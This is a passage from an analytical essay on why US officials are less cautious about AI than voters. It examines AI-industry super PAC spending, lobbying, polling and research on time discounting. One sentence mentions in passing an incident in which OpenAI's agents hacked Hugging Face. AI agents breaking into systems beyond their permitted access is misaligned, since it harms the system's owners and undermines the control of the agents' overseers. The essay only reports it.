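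The congressional results are even harder to interpret, because each voter has one vote to express all her views. A woman who wants frontier models tested before release and also wants strict immigration enforcement may vote Republican, and her ballot won't show her view on testing. Many voters also had no obvious way to vote for caution. In AP-NORC's September poll, about four in ten Americans trusted neither party to handle AI, and super PACs with money from the AI industry supported candidates on both sides.

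Researchers could better isolate the issue by repeating Lundgren and Tallberg's conjoint experiment with imaginary candidates instead of proposals for regulation. They could then estimate how many votes a candidate loses by opposing tests of frontier models. A statewide referendum on such tests would show how many people want them when they have to decide, but not how many would vote against an official who opposed them.

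Abbott, Paxton and Shapiro all became more critical of data centers before anyone had voted, presumably because they feared losing support. An issue can influence policy this way even if it decides few votes. Nobody has shown that officials felt similar pressure over the testing of frontier models.

Voters can also want officials to regulate AI even when the issue has little effect on their vote. Cygnal's respondents put AI last among the reasons for their vote, but when the firm asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, they placed AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. An official could reasonably conclude from these answers that regulating AI would be popular, but that failing to do so would lose her few votes at the next election.

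## Do donors and industry explain the gap?

An official who expects few people to base their vote on AI can go against a cautious majority at little political risk, but she still needs a reason to do so. One hypothesis is that officials are less cautious than voters because the people who fund their campaigns and advise them benefit from faster AI development. This hypothesis is false if officials would have taken the same positions without the money and advice, however much the industry spent.

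It makes several predictions:

- Most of the money and advice that reaches officials should come from people who want fast development and light rules.
- Officials with industry support should be more permissive than colleagues of the same party from similar districts, and they should become more permissive after receiving it.
- The gap should be widest on rules that would cost AI companies the most.
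- Officials who defy the industry should pay a price that their colleagues notice.

The hypothesis would be weaker if officials were permissive before the money arrived, or if they accepted help and then backed strict rules. The similar gap in Britain, where campaigns are much cheaper, already weakens it somewhat.

### Two networks of super PACs

Most of the AI industry's direct election spending in 2026 went through two rival networks. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, supports light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Public First, founded a few months later by former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, supports stronger safeguards. NDTV Profit gives the results for both networks.

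| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending in the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates supported | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates elected | 41 (85%) | 10 (59%) |

Leading the Future gets its money mainly from investors. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among the largest donors.

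Public First's funding is harder to trace. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave $1 million. Anthropic gave at least $20 million to a related nonprofit, Public First Action, on condition that none of it went to elections. The nonprofit doesn't disclose its donors, but Carson told CNBC that they include employees of OpenAI and Google (*What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections*, 2026). According to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), Leading the Future also has a nonprofit arm, which can run advertisements about issues without naming its donors.

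The networks' policies are closer than their rivalry suggests. Both support some guardrails, especially for children. They differ most over preemption, but Carson told CNBC that he could accept it as part of a comprehensive federal law.

Published totals for AI money vary widely because they count different things. For example, Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) gives the amount that Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had raised.

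| Amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $140 million | Money raised by Leading the Future and its affiliates, by their own account, as of April 2026 | Axios |
| $50.3 million | Money that Leading the Future's main committee reported raising directly in 2025 | HR NEWS |
| $117 million | Both networks' midterm spending (54 + 63) | NDTV Profit |
| $79 million | All AI super PACs' spending on 68 House and Senate seats | Stan |
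| $50.7 million | Both networks' spending in the primaries | Sledge |

The $117 million is larger than the $79 million even though the smaller figure covers more groups. Public First's share of the $117 million is self-reported. Such totals can include spending on campaigns for state office, issue advertisements, and transfers to other committees. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports one such transfer, $3 million from Public First to a committee supporting Scott Wiener in California. The $79 million is the better measure of what AI groups spent on elections to Congress.

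The network that wants stricter rules outspent its rival. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI was therefore wrong when he complained in October that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", as quoted in POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026).

The balance does tilt toward light regulation when other donors are included. Meta set up its own super PAC, partly to counter state AI laws (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). Innovation Council Action, another group that favors deregulation, pledged about $100 million (The Next Web, 2026). *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) puts Andreessen and Horowitz's total contributions at $116 million, mainly to Republicans. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million on the election. But donors on that scale also care about taxes, cryptocurrency and immigration, so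 counting all of this as money against AI regulation would be misleading.

### What a win rate can show

Leading the Future's 41 victories are weak evidence of its influence, because it mostly chose candidates who were going to win. For example, a group that supports 40 candidates who each have a 98% chance of winning and 8 who each have a 30% chance should expect about 42 wins (40 × 0.98 + 8 × 0.3), even if its advertisements don't change a single vote.

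The real group came close to doing this. In the spring it supported Republican Senate candidates in Louisiana, Montana and Oklahoma whom President Trump also backed, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*. At least two of the three were already frontrunners. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Public First's lower win rate is also poor evidence of weakness, because most Republicans in close races lost that November, whichever AI group supported them.

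Supporting a sure winner makes sense if the aim is to get access to her once she is in office, and there is good experimental evidence that donors get it. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman (2016) worked with an advocacy group that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. They randomly chose which offices were told that the attendees were donors and which were told only that they were constituents. Senior officials were available three to four times as often when told the attendees were donors. The experiment did not test whether the meetings changed officials' views or votes.

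Industry money can also help a candidate without persuading anyone about AI. An arm of Leading the Future spent about $372,000 on an advertisement for Chris Gober, a Republican House candidate in Texas (Texas Tribune, 2026). The advertisement called him a "Trump conservative" and never explicitly mentioned AI. He won the nomination. The group would have had more reason to mention its views on AI regulation if it had expected Republican voters to share them. An advertisement like this can help elect an official who is permissive on AI in a cautious district, because voters choose him for other reasons.

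### The campaign against Alex Bores

The clearest case of industry money used against a lawmaker over AI regulation is the June 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th Congressional District. As a state assemblyman, Alex Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI. Leading the Future, an industry-funded group, spent more than $8.1 million to defeat him, and he lost.

Bores regulated the industry as a legislator, the industry spent money to defeat him, and his career in office ended. This appears to fit the donor hypothesis, but if money had decided the race, Bores should have won. Public First spent about $15 million to support him, which was about 65% of the two networks' combined spending. (Sledge's analysis of federal records gives a slightly lower combined total, $21.3 million.)

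Bores also "wasn't even close to frontrunner status" in a crowded field when the attacks began, and becoming the industry's first target gave him a boost, according to Weigel (2025) in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the district did not end up with a representative who promised to leave AI companies alone.

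CNBC reports that Leading the Future also supported the version of Bores's law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed, after she had persuaded legislators to weaken its reporting requirements and penalties. The group spent $8 million against Bores largely because he had wanted the stricter version.

The group may have cared less about one House seat than about influencing other candidates. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reports the argument that such spending is mainly a message to candidates who might support stricter rules. A state legislator considering a testing bill may decide against it if she believes it will bring $8 million in hostile advertising when she runs for Congress, far more than most House candidates raise for a primary. The money would then have worked without her losing an election, so a count of defeated regulators would miss its effect.

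Deterrence of this kind is hard to observe, but if it had been strong, politicians should have become more reluctant to sponsor AI rules after June, and there is little sign that they did. The FRONTIER Act appeared in July and the Sanders and Casar bill in September. In November, more than two dozen House members from both parties joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, according to Lau and colleagues. Voters also elected two state legislators who had written AI laws to the House, Wiener and Colorado's Manny Rutinel, both with Public First's help. Some legislators may still have dropped bills that nobody heard about. Others may have concluded that if they were attacked for supporting AI rules, a wealthy group would defend them.

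### Graham, Brockman and Donalds

The industry spent more on South Carolina's Senate race than on any other competitive general election. Two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million to help Darline Graham, the Republican defending the seat, in a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline" during the campaign.

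Reports of the sum also vary. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports more than $2 million, but that figure covers only one committee, American Mission. White (2026) reports nearly $4.1 million in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

The money was not enough for Graham to win, but it may still have helped her. Democrats won across the country, and she might have lost by more without it. However, the nickname suggests that support from AI investors also hurt her by making it easier for her opponent to use the industry's unpopularity against her.

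In a larger example from the same year, cryptocurrency companies spent more than $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown of Ohio out of the Senate, but he won. In 2024, crypto money had helped elect a friendlier Congress, which then passed a law the industry wanted. Weigel pointed out that few Americans own cryptocurrency, while many are angry about AI. Donors' influence over AI policy may therefore shrink as voters pay more attention to the subject, but it could remain strong on technical questions such as how often auditors inspect a frontier model.

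After the Bores primary, Brockman backed out of a second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future, amid protests from OpenAI employees. Donors who need to keep their staff face pressure unrelated to elections. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the super PAC had named, said through a spokesperson in October that he would not give again. That month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, Stan reports.

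Politicians do not always adopt the positions of the donors who back them, and Byron Donalds is the best example. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for him in the race for governor of Florida. He won, and he came out in favor of state AI regulations that the group's funders oppose. Representative-elect Ben McAdams of Utah, a Democrat and one of the group's main beneficiaries, also called for federal guardrails. A super PAC may not coordinate its spending with a candidate, so it cannot openly ask for a promise in return, and it has little recourse until the next election.

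These cases could be exceptions. NDTV Profit reports that Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat whom the network supported with nearly $600,000, stressed "preserving American innovation and competitiveness" in federal legislation, which is close to what the network wants. But Panetta may have held that view before the network spent money on him. To tell whether the money changed candidates' positions, a researcher would need to know what each candidate said before and after the support arrived.

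### Lobbying and access

Lobbying gives companies influence between elections, and spending on it has grown quickly. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reports that Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, a record. Lobbyists have to list the subjects they worked on but not how much they earned from each, so the total probably includes some income from other work.

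Other counts measure lobbying by company. Raw Story cites a figure of $71 million for eight large technology companies in 2025, on all subjects. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) reports that a broader group of companies and trade associations spent $41.8 million in the first half of 2026, 10% more than a year earlier. Six of the companies paid for 324 lobbyists, or about three for every five members of Congress. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

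OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for advanced AI, spend less on lobbying, but their spending is growing faster. POGO, a watchdog group, put their combined lobbying spending in the third quarter of 2026 at about $7.5 million, up 61% in a year. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) notes that the companies' own filings add up to only $5.79 million. It attributes the difference to accounting methods, since Nvidia reported under a tax definition of lobbying and the other two under the lobbying law. The different definitions make the companies hard to compare, but they do not obviously explain why POGO's total is higher.

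The filings also show that total lobbying spending doesn't measure pressure against regulation. Anthropic, which favors stricter rules, spent $2.11 million in that quarter, while OpenAI spent $1.53 million. Anthropic's lobbyists worked on children's online safety, limits on chip exports and a bill to stop data centers from raising household electricity bills. Some of this lobbying would have pushed officials toward the public's position.

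Nvidia's chip sales to China are the best example of a company getting what it wanted. The US government had long blocked Nvidia from selling its most advanced chips there. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell one powerful type of chip to approved Chinese customers, Lau and colleagues report. This decision fits the donor hypothesis better than the argument about a race with China, because the sales would help Chinese developers catch up. Trump may have believed the sales would keep China dependent on American technology. But Huang had cultivated a close relationship with him, and few voters can make such a case to a president in person.

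Some donors also formally advise the White House. Andreessen and Huang sit on its AI advisory council with Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Oracle's Larry Ellison, according to Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics. Andreessen is thus funding a campaign against state AI laws while advising the administration that is trying to override them. Advisers can influence policy without an election at stake, which matters because the gap with the public is widest at the White House and the Constitution bars Trump from running for a third term.

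### Research on whose preferences count

Political scientists have tested whether American policy in general follows what the rich want. In the best-known study, *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Page collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked whether people supported a specific change in federal policy. For each change, they estimated support among people at the middle and the 90th percentile of the income distribution, counted the powerful interest groups on each side, and checked whether the government made the change within four years.

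Gilens and Page found that the opinions of middle-income people, taken alone, predicted policy fairly well. The relationship almost disappeared once they accounted for the opinions of the affluent and the positions of interest groups. On a scale where each factor runs from 0 to 1, the estimated effect was 0.76 for the affluent, 0.56 for interest groups and 0.03 for middle-income people. Middle-income people often got what they wanted, but apparently only because the affluent wanted it too.

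Critics dispute how much the method can show. The opinions of the two income groups were highly correlated (0.78), so few cases reveal which group officials were following. Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, found in simulations that the statistical model could greatly underestimate the influence of average citizens. Gilens replied that the simulations were flawed.

Enns (2015) raised a different objection in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, finding that middle-income and affluent people usually rank policies in much the same order. This leaves less room for unequal influence than the differences in their support suggest. Suppose 80% of middle-income people support an AI testing law and 50% support a tax cut, compared with 65% and 35% of the affluent. The groups differ by 15 points on both policies, but both prefer the testing law. If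 officials pass the more popular policy, they will pass the testing law whichever group they listen to.

AI regulation may be a case of this kind. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, elites also preferred safety to innovation, though less strongly than others did. A government that listened only to them would probably still regulate AI. If Gilens and Page's results help explain the gap on AI, the influence of organized business is a more likely reason than that of the affluent in general. The affluent citizen in their study earned about $146,000 a year in 2012 dollars, so their findings about the affluent may not apply to people as rich as Andreessen.

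They also found that even when 80% of the public supported a change, the government made it only about 43% of the time. This weakens the case for blaming the AI industry in particular. Majorities in American politics often fail to get a new law within four years, so it is not unusual that Congress had not passed a popular testing law by December 2026, and AI money would not be needed to explain it.

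### What technology donors believe

The donor hypothesis also assumes that donors oppose regulation because they gain from faster AI development, but they may oppose it because they think it does harm. *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra, 2019) reports a survey of more than 600 founders and leaders of technology companies and compares them with campaign donors and the general public.

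The entrepreneurs were liberal on social questions, trade and redistribution but conservative on regulation, which is an unusual combination. Many supported higher taxes on people like themselves, which they would probably have opposed if they had simply followed their financial interests. Computer science students had similar attitudes, which suggests that some people distrust regulation before they have a company to protect.

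The survey took place in 2017, before anyone had released a frontier model, and did not cover AI safety rules. Technology leaders have since divided over AI, so the industry does not share a single interest in speed. Amodei, for example, has asked for slower development and funded candidates who support regulation, though his motives are also open to question because strict rules can burden smaller competitors more than a large company.

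Money may distort policy even if donors are sincere. If a small group honestly believes that regulation is harmful and can pay to have officials hear its arguments, policy may move as far from the majority's view as it would if the group were greedy. Evidence that donors are sincere refutes the hypothesis's claim about their motives, but does not show whether officials would have acted differently without the money.

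### Money against the rival explanations

The timing favors sincere disagreement as an explanation for the original push against state AI laws. The House passed the ten-year moratorium in May 2025 and Trump called for preemption in July, but Leading the Future did not launch until August. Brockman gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC aligned with Trump, in September, according to Fox News' *Trump-aligned super PAC enters 2026 midterms with nearly $300M war chest*. Leading the Future and Brockman's donation came too late to cause these Republican positions, but they may have rewarded them and made them harder to abandon. Large technology companies had already been lobbying for years, so their influence could have started earlier.

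Party explains members' positions better than super PAC money does. Leading the Future has an arm for each party and supported many Democrats, yet in the NOTUS database most Republicans were positive about AI and few Democrats were. If the super PAC's money were the main influence, that divide should be smaller. This comparison doesn't rule out the influence of other donors, because Andreessen, Horowitz and Musk gave mainly to Republicans, which makes it hard to tell whether the party or its donors made Republican members permissive.

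Party loyalty and industry lobbying both failed to save the moratorium, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1. Both seem to matter less when officials can side with their own state governments and with parents who have lost children.

Institutional obstruction, such as the filibuster, explains much of Congress's inaction but none of Trump's choices about his own orders. It also makes money more effective, because an industry needs the support of only a minority of senators to stop a testing law. Modest influence may therefore be enough to block a popular law, though it could never get an unpopular one passed. After the election, Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, reminded his opponents that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate".

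Money is therefore unlikely to be the main reason that officials are less cautious than voters. The permissive position came before most of the election spending, support for it among members divides more by party than by donor, and the industry funded both sides. Money more plausibly affects the content of rules that voters don't follow closely and the chance that a bill stalls. The evidence for these effects is weaker than either network's critics claim, and more of it concerns access to the president than advertisements.

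The next vote on preemption will allow a better test. Researchers could compare each member in a safe seat whom Leading the Future supported with an unsupported member of the same party who holds an equally safe seat and had said similar things about AI before 2026. If the supported members vote for preemption more often, the money probably had some effect. If both groups vote the same way, Leading the Future mostly spent its money on people who already agreed with it.

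## Is the public worried about the long run?

A person who wants AI slowed may be thinking of her grandchildren or of next month's electricity bill, and most polls on pace and regulation would record the same answer. At least three different attitudes could produce it:

- Patience is the weight a person gives to outcomes that come later. A patient person may accept a cost today to prevent a harm in 2070.
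- Risk aversion is a preference for a safe outcome over a gamble, even if the gamble is better on average. It has nothing to do with dates.
- Fear of near-term loss is the expectation that something bad, such as a layoff, will happen soon.

Risk aversion can make a person cautious even if he is optimistic. Suppose a man rates his present life at 50 and thinks that rapid AI development is equally likely to raise it to 110 or lower it to 0. The average is 55, which is better than his present life, but he is risk-averse enough to prefer keeping the 50. He could support a pause while expecting AI to do more good than harm.

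A very impatient person could also support a pause. Suppose a woman discounts the future at 30% a year and thinks she has a 20% chance of losing her job to AI, a loss she rates at 100. A pause would halve that chance, a benefit worth 10 to her before discounting, but would impose a burden she rates at 4 today. The table shows what the pause is worth to her, and to a patient woman with the same beliefs, depending on when the job loss would come.

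| Yearly discount rate | Loss in 2 years | Loss in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5.9, so she supports the pause | 0.05, so she opposes it |
| 2% | 9.6, so she supports the pause | 6.7, so she supports it |

The two women agree about the loss in two years and disagree only about the distant one. A pollster could tell them apart only by asking about a distant harm, and the usual questions about whether AI is moving too fast don't include a date.

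### What people fear

The most widespread fear is about jobs. In an October 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% of registered voters saw AI as a threat to American workers. Fewer saw competition from foreign workers (74%), large corporations (73%) or illegal immigration (60%) as a threat to them.

In the same poll, 62% said that AI could get out of control and put the future of humankind at risk, so at least 46% of voters (84 + 62 − 100) had both fears. The share was roughly the same in August 2025, before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Voters may have had a settled view that the news confirmed, or a vague one that the news did not affect.

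"Could" is also a low bar, since a person who sees a 1% chance of disaster can truthfully say yes. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024) asked British adults for a probability. About 24% saw more than a 10% chance that a superintelligence would cause human extinction within 100 years, 10 points below the share for climate change and 10 points above the share for an asteroid. The countries and dates differ, but the British result suggests that many people who accept that AI could end humanity don't consider it likely.

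Even questions that use the word "likely" can exaggerate the fear, because some people tend to agree with whatever statement they are given. In a 2023 survey of Americans by the Sentience Institute, a research organization, 48% were concerned that "AI is likely to cause human extinction." But when the institute asked in the same survey whether people supported government regulation that slows AI development, 71% did, and when it asked whether they opposed it, 37% did. These shares add up to 108%, so some people probably agreed with whichever version they read.

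In surveys that compare fears about AI, everyday harms usually rank first. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of surveys from several countries, finds that people worry mainly about jobs, privacy and loss of control, and that fewer fear an existential disaster. In an older American survey that it cites, 12% feared a catastrophic outcome from high-level AI. Dupont and colleagues found that the British worried most about people using AI to make fake images or videos that damage someone's reputation, a harm that already occurs.

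A ranking of worries doesn't show how much people would give up to prevent each one. A homeowner may worry more often about a leaking roof than about a fire and still pay for fire insurance. Ordinary people seem to take large-scale dangers at least as seriously as specialists do. Hatz and colleagues cite a comparison of US voters and AI experts in which the voters considered society-wide risks more likely and more damaging than the experts did.

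The Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey from early 2026 asked about several harms that would arrive soon. Among employed Americans, 41% were somewhat or very worried about losing their job or some of their hours because of AI. The share was 50% among Democrats and 32% among Republicans. Of all respondents, 49% opposed new data centers in their area, including 31% who strongly opposed them. Few of these opponents would have expected the noise or higher bills to be decades away. Only 14% of respondents expected AI to have a positive effect on household utility costs.

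Far more people see a threat to American workers (84%) than fear for their own work (41%). These figures come from different polls, and voters include retired people, but the 43-point gap suggests that many people worry about other people's jobs. If so, their caution is less selfish than it looks. It may still be about the near future, because people can care deeply about their neighbors and hardly think about those who will live in 2100.

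Annenberg also asked about AI's effect on the United States over the next 10 years. Forty-two percent expected it to be negative, 17% positive and 32% equally positive and negative. Most candidates don't look a decade ahead when they campaign, so this is some evidence that people's concern extends past the next election. But the question doesn't distinguish a person who expects layoffs next spring from one who expects a disaster in 2035.

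### How soon people expect advanced AI

Fear of human extinction is concern for the distant future only if people think the danger is far off. In the Sentience Institute's survey, the median American expected artificial general intelligence in two years, and human-level AI and superintelligence in five. At the time, forecasters on the website Metaculus predicted general intelligence in 2032, about nine years away.

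The institute did not define any of these terms. Some respondents may have thought that a chatbot able to discuss any subject was already close to "general" intelligence. The median is therefore a poor guide to what people expected AI to do, but it shows that they did not think advanced AI was generations away.

British adults expected a somewhat longer wait. Dupont and colleagues report that 47% thought an AI as smart as a human would exist by the end of the 2030s, and 20% thought one already existed. Both surveys are two to three years old. About half of Americans said in March 2026 that AI was moving faster than they had expected, so people may now give earlier dates.

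An impatient person cares much less about a harm 15 years away than about one five years away. At a discount rate of 30% a year, a harm five years away counts for 27% as much as the same harm today, and one 15 years away for 2%. At 5% a year, the figures are 78% and 48%. Someone who thinks a superintelligence might kill her would therefore need very little patience to support a pause if she expects it within five years, and more if she expects it at the end of the 2030s.

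A technology can also do harm long after it arrives. A voter could expect human-level AI in 2028 but think people will lose control of it gradually over the following 50 years. To distinguish her from a voter who expects an immediate disaster, a pollster could describe the same accident to everyone but randomly tell half of them that it would happen in 5 years and the other half in 50. If support for testing frontier models were about the same in both groups, the public's caution would extend to the long run. If support were much lower in the 50-year group, most of the caution would be about the near future.

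### Why people discount the benefits of policy

Political scientists have run similar experiments on other subjects. *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2012) used a 2008 survey about Social Security, the US public pension program, to test whether Americans prefer policies with early benefits and, if so, why.

*Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2013) describes the experiment. Everyone read about a reform that would modestly raise taxes and trim benefits now to prevent much larger tax increases and benefit cuts when the program ran short of money. Some respondents, chosen at random, read that the shortage would otherwise come in 5 years, and the rest read 40 years. Support for the reform was nearly 20% higher among those who read 5 years.

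This looks like impatience, but people could also prefer the quicker benefit because they doubt the slower one will arrive. Over 40 years, economic forecasts may prove wrong, and a later government may spend the savings on something else. Simple tests of patience have the same problem. Someone who takes $100 today over $150 in a year may be impatient, or may not trust whoever promised the $150.

Jacobs and Matthews found that doubt explained most of the difference. When they assured some respondents that the reform would be "easy to carry out", the effect of timing shrank significantly. Timing mattered only to people with little trust in government. They found little sign that people placed a low value on the future or objected because they might not live to see the benefits.

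In later experiments, people also preferred earlier benefits, but the findings on the role of trust conflict. In a Finnish conjoint experiment, policies that would pay off in 20 to 30 years were slightly less popular than those that would pay off within two years, while a delay of 5 to 10 years made no noticeable difference. A person's trust in politicians made no significant difference either, which counts against the explanation that Jacobs and Matthews favor.

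In *Policy discounting across and beyond the lifespan*, Barnfield (2024) tested another explanation, that people want to be alive when the benefits come. He asked 2,405 British adults to choose between pairs of life-saving policies that varied in cost, number of lives saved (from 500 to 100,000) and how long the benefits would take to arrive.

Participants preferred earlier benefits to later ones, even when none of them would live to see either. People aged 55 and over were 19 percentage points less likely to choose a policy that would pay off in 50 years than one that would pay off in 10. For a payoff in 100 years, the drop was 32 points. But support did not fall especially sharply at the end of a person's expected lifetime. Adults under 35, for example, cared more about the difference between 65 and 100 years than about the difference between 50 and 65. Parents gave much the same answers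 as people without children.

The number of lives saved mattered more than when they were saved. People much preferred saving 100,000 lives in the distant future to saving 500 within their lifetimes. Barnfield rightly takes this as evidence that they are willing to wait for larger benefits, but the choice doesn't require great patience, because the distant policy saves 200 times as many lives. If it saves them in 100 years and the other policy takes 10, anyone who discounts the future at less than about 6% a year should choose the distant one.

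These studies make it more plausible that citizens could support precautions against a distant AI disaster, but they didn't cover AI, and the experimenters told participants what the benefits would be. With AI, people have to judge for themselves whether the danger is real. Someone who cares about the year 2100 may still oppose a precaution against a danger she thinks is imaginary.

If Jacobs and Matthews are right about trust, people who distrust the government should also be less willing to support AI rules that would take decades to pay off. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found related evidence in the Sentience Institute's 2023 data. People with more trust in government were more likely to support both slowing AI development and banning advanced AI. People who considered AI riskier were also more supportive, while those who trusted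 AI companies were less supportive.

But many Americans want more AI regulation even though they doubt the government would do it well. They may expect the benefits soon, before a later government could abandon the policy. They may also think less can go wrong. A requirement to test a model before release can take effect this year, whereas a pension reform depends on governments saving money for decades. If this explanation is correct, support for precaution would weaken when a proposal required a long commitment, such as an international agreement that every future president would have to keep.

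### Are politicians more short-sighted than citizens?

An official may ignore the public's caution because she is less patient than her voters, or because she thinks they are impatient and will soon forget the subject. There is more evidence about the second explanation.

*Long-term policymaking and politicians' beliefs about voters* (Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas, 2023) asked more than 1,500 local politicians in Canada, over several years, what they would do about a failing bridge. They could choose a quick repair that would last 10 years, or a new bridge that would last at least 60 years but take five years to build, with longer journeys for residents in the meantime.

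The researchers also asked politicians whether voters focus on the short term or the long term. Of those who answered, 48% leaned toward saying the short term, 35% leaned toward the long term, and 17% chose the midpoint. Politicians who believed voters looked further ahead were more likely to choose the new bridge. Describing the traffic problems more vividly mainly affected politicians who thought voters were short-sighted. How close a politician was to the next election made no meaningful difference.

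These beliefs may not have caused the choices. A politician who already prefers long-lasting solutions may assume that her voters do too, and officials often overestimate how many people agree with them. A bridge is also an easier case than AI, because everyone knows an old bridge will eventually fail. Still, the study suggests that officials' beliefs about voters' patience could matter for AI policy. A member of Congress who thinks voters worry only about next year's jobs might offer retraining for laid-off workers and neglect the risk of losing control of frontier models. Yet 62% of voters in a Reuters/Ipsos poll said they saw that risk.

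Fewer studies compare politicians with citizens directly. *Nonrepresentative Representatives* compared sitting politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel with people outside politics on a set of decision tasks. The politicians had "distinct" time preferences, which doesn't necessarily mean they were less patient. They were also more likely to persist with a losing investment and to stay with a policy presented as the status quo. Officials who favor the status quo might resist new AI rules in a country that has none, however much they valued the future, but defend existing rules in a country that has them.

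### Could caution be the short-sighted choice?

Some people think that those who want to slow AI are the ones neglecting the future. The argument has three steps:

1. AI will bring large medical and economic gains, and most of the people who benefit will be future patients and workers.
2. Slowing AI would delay those gains or prevent them.
3. So people who slow AI to protect today's jobs and electricity bills put themselves ahead of those who come later.

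A White House official drew a similar contrast when Reuters asked about voters' fears for their jobs. The official said the administration wanted a booming economy with many opportunities for workers and little volatility from "any short-term disruptions." On that view, the public sees the disruptions but underrates the boom that will follow.

Many people expect AI to bring some benefits. In Annenberg's survey, 57% expected it to have a positive effect on medical research and discoveries, by far the most hopeful result for any of the seven areas covered. But only 19% expected a positive effect on the economy. In Britain, Dupont and colleagues found that people most often recognized faster scientific progress and higher productivity as benefits, while just 5% thought AI was likely to raise workers' wages. People who want AI slowed may therefore care about the future but doubt that they or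 their children will share in the economic gains.

Delaying AI could lead to deaths. If AI would produce a treatment that saves 10,000 people a year, a pause that delayed the treatment by two years would result in 20,000 deaths, which are as permanent as any the pause might prevent. A supporter of the pause could answer that it also reduces the risk of a catastrophe. If it lowered the chance of an accident that kills 10 million people by one percentage point, it would save 100,000 lives on average. If it lowered the chance by only a tenth of a point, it would save 10,000, fewer than the number lost to the delay. The two sides could value future lives equally and disagree only about these probabilities.

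The economic version of the argument is stronger against a ban than against a pause. If AI would raise economic growth from 2% to 3% a year, a country that banned it permanently would be about 25% poorer after 30 years than one that adopted it immediately. A country that waited two years before adopting it would be only about 2% poorer. That is still a lot of money, but a person who cares about the long run could reasonably pay it to reduce the chance of a disaster nobody could recover from.

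A short pause could become a long one, however, if officials keep extending it or if companies and researchers leave. A person who expects this should count much more than two years of lost growth. Someone who expects rival countries to keep developing AI in the meantime should expect the pause to prevent fewer accidents.

The second step of the argument also depends on which AI a government slows. A rule that delays the most capable general-purpose models might not affect a specialized program that searches for new drugs. But if the general models are better at discovering drugs, exempting the specialized program would preserve only part of the medical benefit.

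The British public seems to distinguish between slowing AI and giving it up. In the survey by Dupont and colleagues, 17% wanted an immediate ban on new AI research and 40% called a ban a bad idea, though about half were open to one at some point. Asked to choose between responsible development that might let countries like China take the lead and rapid development to stay at the technological frontier, 43% chose the first and 39% the second. People on both sides gave long-term reasons. Some feared falling behind economically or depending on other countries' technology, while others said it would be hard to make AI safe after the fact.

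## What does this do to the argument that democracy is short-sighted?

Much of the public's caution about AI concerns the near future, while some officials resist that caution because they fear what China could do decades from now. So AI could count either for or against the claim that democracy is short-sighted, depending partly on which version of the claim is meant. Political theorists have made several versions, and voters are to blame in only some of them.

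### Voters, officials or the system

Thompson (2010), in *Representing future generations*, calls the problem "presentism", a bias in the law that favors present generations over future ones. He traces it to four sources:

- People tend to prefer the immediate to the distant, both in what they fear and in what they want. Political leaders share this tendency.
- Democracies give great weight to what citizens think of the laws that affect them, and people who don't yet exist cannot offer an opinion.
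- Officials hold power for a limited time, so even well-meaning ones look for results before they leave.
- Older citizens are numerous, and laws tend to favor them. Thompson's example is Social Security, which taxes younger people who cannot expect a proportionate return.

If voters became perfectly patient tomorrow, everything on this list except the preference for the immediate could remain.

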